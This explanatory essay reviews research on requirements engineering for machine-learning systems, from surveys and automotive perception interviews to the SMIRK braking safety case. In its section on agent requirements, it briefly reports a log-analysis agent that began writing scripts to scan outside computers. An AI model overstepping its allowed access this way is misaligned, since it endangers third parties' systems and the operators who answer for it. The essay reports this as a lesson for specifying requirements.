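Verification and validation continue after release. Vogelsang and Borg want the requirements engineer to specify which anomalies in incoming data could cause unreasonable behaviour and when to retrain. For instance, if the yearly income field contains a monthly income, the system could pass the application to a person. In the compilation analogy, each retraining produces a new program from new source material, so the bank should check the new data against the same requirements every time.

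Many organisations do not yet do this. Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, report on the survey of 188 practitioners, which ran in early 2022. About 71% of those who answered said their organisation did not follow MLOps, a set of practices for running models that includes automated retraining, though some of these organisations may have retrained by hand. A third said that models were monitored in fewer than a fifth of deployed projects. Respondents most often monitored inputs and outputs (63%), and only 13% reported monitoring fairness.

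### Who should do the work

Vogelsang and Borg argue that data scientists currently make most decisions about selecting and preparing data, although these decisions should rest on an understanding of the business and its needs. They therefore see these decisions as a job for requirements engineers. This argument is their own, though they planned to ask requirements engineers later whether machine learning changes their work.

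*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* reports survey results on who currently handles requirements in machine learning projects. Respondents could name more than one role, and 56% named project leaders, 55% data scientists, 30% business analysts and 11% requirements engineers. Data scientists were the largest group of respondents and only two people identified as requirements engineers, so the figures may overstate the data scientists' part. Notebooks, which are interactive files for code and data analysis, were the most common place to document requirements (37%), and 17% of respondents said their projects did not document requirements at all.

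The survey supports Vogelsang and Borg's emphasis on data. Respondents considered data quality critical more often than any other quality requirement (70%), and 57% counted aligning requirements with data among the most difficult tasks. In free-text answers, they reported trouble understanding the business problem, unclear goals and domain experts who had little time for the project. A requirements engineer might help with the first two, but can't learn much from an expert who has little time. The survey did not compare projects with and without requirements engineers.

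*Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) divides the work differently. Its method covers 59 concerns and leaves tasks such as selecting data and judging its quality mainly to data scientists and domain experts. Requirements engineers mediate trade-offs, for example when a faster model would be less accurate.

A recent case from Brazil suggests that authority matters as much as skill. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, followed a project to sort citizens' proposals to the government by theme, using 43 project documents from 15 months and six interviews. The team needed a list of themes before it could label any training data. A draft passed through several hands and seemed nearly finished when someone rejected it on business grounds. The team finally adapted an existing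 government vocabulary, which managers knew but which was far from citizens' own language. Nobody had clear authority to decide what the themes should be. A requirements engineer could have pointed this out, but someone in government would still have had to decide. (This is a single case, and the first author belonged to the project team.)

Gopinath and colleagues describe a similar gap in industry. Teams were responsible for particular sources, models or checks, but no one was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. More than half of the participants worked in automotive and safety-critical AI, so other industries may differ. Still, there is better evidence for making one person responsible for data requirements than for requiring that person to be a requirements engineer.

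### Requirements discovered by building

Vogelsang and Borg's advice assumes that a team can write down much of what it wants, including numerical targets, before it trains a model. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, found a different pattern in interviews with 36 practitioners. The practitioners built agents, systems in which a language model uses tools such as databases to carry out tasks for a user. The resulting theory, Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery (BARD), describes a loop of four phases:

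1. Scoping: the team starts from a vague need and decides which parts require an agent.
2. Building: it chooses a model and tools and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model.
3. Evaluating: it runs the agent repeatedly on test sets and unusual cases, because the same input can produce different outputs, and a person signs off.
4. Discovering: failures reveal requirements that nobody had stated, and these become criteria for the next round.

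One team reviewed its agent's failures and added a requirement to avoid unfounded confidence, which delayed the release. In another project, an agent that analysed logs took its role as an "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside computers. The team could have banned this only if someone had anticipated it.

Teams can also discover requirements late when they build conventional models. In the Brazilian project, Ferreira and colleagues reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria, but the team had formally recorded only 38 of them. Many emerged when people saw results. Experts could say that a sample was "still very far off", but nobody had set a threshold for acceptance.

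BARD implies that a team may not know what its targets should measure until it has seen the system fail. This is less of a problem for the loan model, because borrowers eventually repay or default. The bank can therefore choose recall and the false positive rate at the start and settle the exact numbers after a trial. If the bank also wants an agent to answer borrowers' questions, it may need to watch early versions before it can list the kinds of bad answer that matter.

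A team that sets criteria late may lower its standard to match whatever it has built. Cannavale and colleagues advise agreeing early with clients that acceptance will depend on repeated runs, test sets and edge cases. The bank could also set some limits before building, such as that the agent must never change the terms of a loan, and keep some test cases hidden until the end. Data requirements still apply, since BARD includes requirements on the data an agent needs and the quality of that data.

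BARD describes how practitioners say they work, and the interviews can't show that discovering requirements leads to better agents than specifying them early. One participant had worked on a small, well-defined project where the first written requirements were largely right. Cannavale and colleagues also expect the theory to fit less well in heavily regulated or safety-critical fields, where more must be specified in advance. P4's five-year minimum, for example, applies before anyone trains a model.

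## How has the study influenced later research and the specification of safety?

Later researchers mostly cite Vogelsang and Borg for raising the subject early, which is fair for a study based on four interviews. Cannavale and colleagues, for example, trace the field's early research agendas to this study, another workshop paper from the same 2019 conference, and Dalpiaz and Niu's column.

Other citations overstate the study's findings. In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, Alenezi credits it with finding that analysts must reason about "achievable performance before commitments are made". Vogelsang and Borg do want measurable targets, but they leave out whether machine learning suits a problem, which is where a team would judge feasibility. They also quote the view that nobody can estimate achievable accuracy in advance.

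### Interviews on automotive perception

Vogelsang and Borg also planned to interview requirements engineers and people who build safety-critical systems. Borg later co-wrote a study that included both, *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), although the paper does not describe it as a sequel. It reports seven group interviews with 19 people at five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants worked on perception, the part of a driving system that detects people, vehicles and lanes from sensor data. They included a requirements engineer, a system safety engineer and a compliance officer.

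About 90% of the participants discussed how to break a requirement on the whole function down into requirements on its parts. They found this hardest for data and annotations (the labels attached to data, such as a box drawn around a pedestrian in an image). One participant could work out roughly what accuracy a function needed, but not how precisely annotators had to draw the boxes, because that depends on how the software uses them. Developers would have to translate the required accuracy into a requirement on the annotations, and "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Another participant thought the range of possible inputs was too large for any single set of data requirements.

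Redundancy can help teams turn a very strict safety goal into targets they can test. One participant gave the example of a top-level goal of no more than one collision in a billion hours, which no team could test directly on a camera model. Another described running several algorithms and sensors in parallel so that they are unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If three detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100, a rate that can be tested, and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. The calculation fails if fog affects all the sensors or if all three models learned from data with the same gap.

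Participants used the operational design domain to decide which data to collect. This domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which a driving function is meant to work. A team can compare its images with the listed conditions and collect more where the model performs badly, for instance at night or in snow. Rare material is still hard to find, and one participant mentioned the difficulty of getting images with animals in them. The vehicle must also detect when it has left the domain. Several participants expected to start with rough requirements and refine them through testing, and Cannavale and colleagues later found a similar approach among developers of agents.

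Habibullah and colleagues say their finding that quality is hard to quantify echoes the 2019 study, but the difficulty is not quite the same. In 2019, data scientists complained that customers misunderstood performance measures, and better training in statistics might help with that. It would not help the specialists in the automotive interviews, who did not know what number would be safe. One asked whether a recall of 100% with a precision of 50% would be good enough. The answer depends on what the car does after a false alarm, since a warning light is much less dangerous than full braking on a fast road.

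In *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) analyse other themes from the same interviews, so the two papers count as one body of evidence. They mainly add findings about contracts between carmakers and suppliers. Carmakers normally buy parts by sending suppliers a specification, but the researchers found no common way to specify data or annotations. One participant described abstract demands from customers, such as never missing a pedestrian. Another said that inconsistent labels were a bigger problem than imprecise boxes, because hundreds of annotators had interpreted the specification differently and gave the same type of object different classes in different images.

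Practitioners at a follow-up workshop agreed, giving annotation consistency more votes than any other annotation topic and pixel precision none. However, they cast only 31 votes on these topics, and consistency received five (16%), one more than the topics in joint second place.

Heyn and colleagues also cite the 2019 study for a gap in understanding between customers and data scientists, and they attribute this gap to a lack of proper data specifications. The 2019 interviewees described the gap, but the explanation appears to be Heyn and colleagues' own.

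### Training data, monitors and annotation

Ten interviews from a separate study support some of these points. For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners from the automotive, telecommunications and other industries, and two academics with industrial experience. One interviewee's team had a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and did not know what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Vogelsang and Borg had advised specifying how diverse the examples must be, but several of these interviewees had no way to measure diversity. A team can still count images for each condition it has thought of, but this misses conditions it did not anticipate.

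Interviewees got little help from safety standards. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, gives guidance on acceptable failure rates for hardware but, according to one interviewee, not for software. Teams therefore often rely on a runtime monitor, which checks the model's input or output as it runs and intervenes when either looks doubtful. One interviewee warned that a monitor lowers the true positive rate because it sometimes rejects correct detections.

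Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, looked more closely at the guidelines given to annotators. They held 19 interviews with people from six companies and four research organisations, and problems with rare or ambiguous cases came up in 16 interviews. For example, guidelines may not make clear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One interviewee thought it contradictory to ask for concise guidelines that also cover every detail. The same interviewee said that fixing errors caused by tight budgets had cost three times more than labelling the data properly at the start. Interviewees recommended keeping a version history of the guidelines, so that a team knows which rules applied to each batch of images.

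Several of the same researchers then developed DARS to write such instructions. Before labelling starts, the system's owners and the annotators fill in a card that covers the purpose of the data, the conditions it should represent, legal limits, tools, quality checks and who may change the guidelines. They then write individual rules for standard cases, edge cases and exceptions. For example, a standard rule might be to label every person on the road as a pedestrian, an edge-case rule might include a construction worker half hidden by a barrier, and an exception might exclude a person's reflection in a shop window.

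Eric Knauss, a software engineering researcher in Gothenburg, co-wrote all five of these papers on interviews and annotation. His co-authors vary and the later interviews are new, but the papers' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated research groups would be.

### SMIRK, from braking to data

SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car, is a worked example of what the interviewees found difficult. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built the system and published its code, its data and a safety case for its machine learning component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building such arguments about machine learning, which calls for 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

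The operational design domain is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. SMIRK decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. The radar detects an object and calculates that the car will hit it in less than four seconds.
2. A detector, trained on labelled images, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
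3. If it finds one, a second model checks whether the image resembles the training data. This model compresses the image and reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large error leads SMIRK to reject the detection.
4. If the detection also passes a plausibility check, the car brakes.

The table follows one chain of requirements from the braking function down to the data.

| Level | Requirement |
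|---|---|
| Whole system | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Pedestrian recognition | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when a collision is less than four seconds away |
| Numerical target | Miss no more than 7% within 50 m |
| Relevant data | Images show a road within the design domain, from the position of the car's camera |
| Complete data | Images cover every type of pedestrian in the domain, distances from 10 to 100 m, and partial views |
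| Balanced data | The mix of examples is fair with respect to gender and age |
| Accurate data | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger in any dimension than necessary |

The words "only if" lead to a parallel chain of requirements. Braking hard for a traffic cone can also be fatal, so the system must reject unfamiliar input and produce no more than 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m.

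Borg and colleagues show which data requirements support which safety requirements but do not calculate one from the other. They adapted the limits of 7% and 0.1% from earlier research rather than deriving them from the risk of a collision. The data requirements also contain few numbers. For instance, they require images of every type of pedestrian but set no minimum number for any type. Deriving quantified data requirements from a function is thus as hard here as the automotive interviewees described.

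The dataset meets the completeness requirement only as a whole. The simulator offered eight human figures, and the team used different ones for training and testing because the images were otherwise so similar. The training figures were three adults in casual or business clothes. An independent team then verified the detector on a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. This split made the test demanding, but it also left the training data without any children or construction workers.

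### What the targets hid

The detector failed one of its targets on the verification data, and the check for unfamiliar input corrected this at a price.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

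The check reduced false positives from 330 to 23, but misses within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927. An interviewee had described this kind of loss of true positives to Heyn and colleagues. The miss rate was still under 7%, so the complete system met this target.

The last row is less clear. Borg and colleagues' written requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of sequences, but they report the results against a limit of 3%. The complete system passes at 3% and fails at 1%, so a safety assessor would need to know which limit they intended.

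A detection counts as a false positive when its box overlaps the true box too little, even if there is a pedestrian inside, so the false positive figure doesn't directly measure needless braking. About half of the detector's 330 false positives were children with badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would have been right. The rest were mostly pyramids, which stood in for unfamiliar objects, and the check rejected all the pyramids. The target therefore mixes a dangerous error with a harmless one, and Borg and colleagues advise training team members in what such measures mean.

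The system meets its miss-rate limit on average, but not for the construction worker. The check added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. The three verification figures appeared in the same scenarios, so each accounts for roughly 30,700 images at that distance, which puts the construction worker's miss rate at about 8%. This is probably because the work clothes differed from the three outfits used to train the model. Borg and colleagues examined children separately, as the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of only 0.81% within 50 m, but they did not examine the construction worker separately.

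Recall was also low for occluded pedestrians, which the team defined as those partly outside the camera's view. With the check, the system found 78% of them, compared with 97% of pedestrians overall. They made up only about 0.5% of the pedestrian images, so missing all of them would have lowered the overall figure by less than half a percentage point. Borg and colleagues reported results for such subgroups, which lets readers find the weakness, but set no separate numerical target for any of them. The system would have failed a requirement that the 7% limit hold for each type of pedestrian.

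The camera takes ten images a second, so SMIRK can miss a pedestrian in one image and still detect them in another. But once SMIRK has rejected an object as unfamiliar, it keeps rejecting it, so a single error can prevent braking altogether. In 25 simulated runs with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker, the car braked every time but still hit the pedestrian twice. One of these collisions happened at almost full speed, after the pedestrian had started 20 m away and run towards the car. The car never braked for a geometric shape. These runs show that SMIRK's components work together, but they are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent, and all took place in a simulator. Borg and colleagues expect the work on data to be among the parts that would change most for a real vehicle.

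### How much SMIRK owes to the 2019 study

Borg and colleagues do not cite Vogelsang and Borg's 2019 paper in their work on SMIRK, although SMIRK looks like an application of the paper's advice. It has quantitative targets, explicit data requirements and a high priority for fairness. Borg worked on both, and both are linked to SMILE, a Swedish research programme. Borg and colleagues do cite his earlier review of research on verifying machine learning, and they credit Horkoff's 2019 paper for the idea of adding fairness and interpretability to the standard list of qualities.

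The data requirements also have a different origin. Their four headings (relevant, complete, balanced and accurate) come from Ashmore and colleagues' survey of how to assure machine learning. Most of the individual requirements are adapted from those Gauerhof and colleagues wrote for detecting pedestrians at crossings, and the overall process comes from AMLAS. Borg may well have brought ideas from the interviews to the project, but the published record does not show it. Safety researchers had their own reasons to write data requirements, since they could not otherwise argue that a trained model was safe.

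Standards for road vehicles have since come to include data requirements as well. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence that ISO published in 2024, describes a life cycle for datasets that includes requirements, safety analysis, verification, validation and maintenance. Carmakers that follow it have to write data requirements even if their engineers don't know about the 2019 study.
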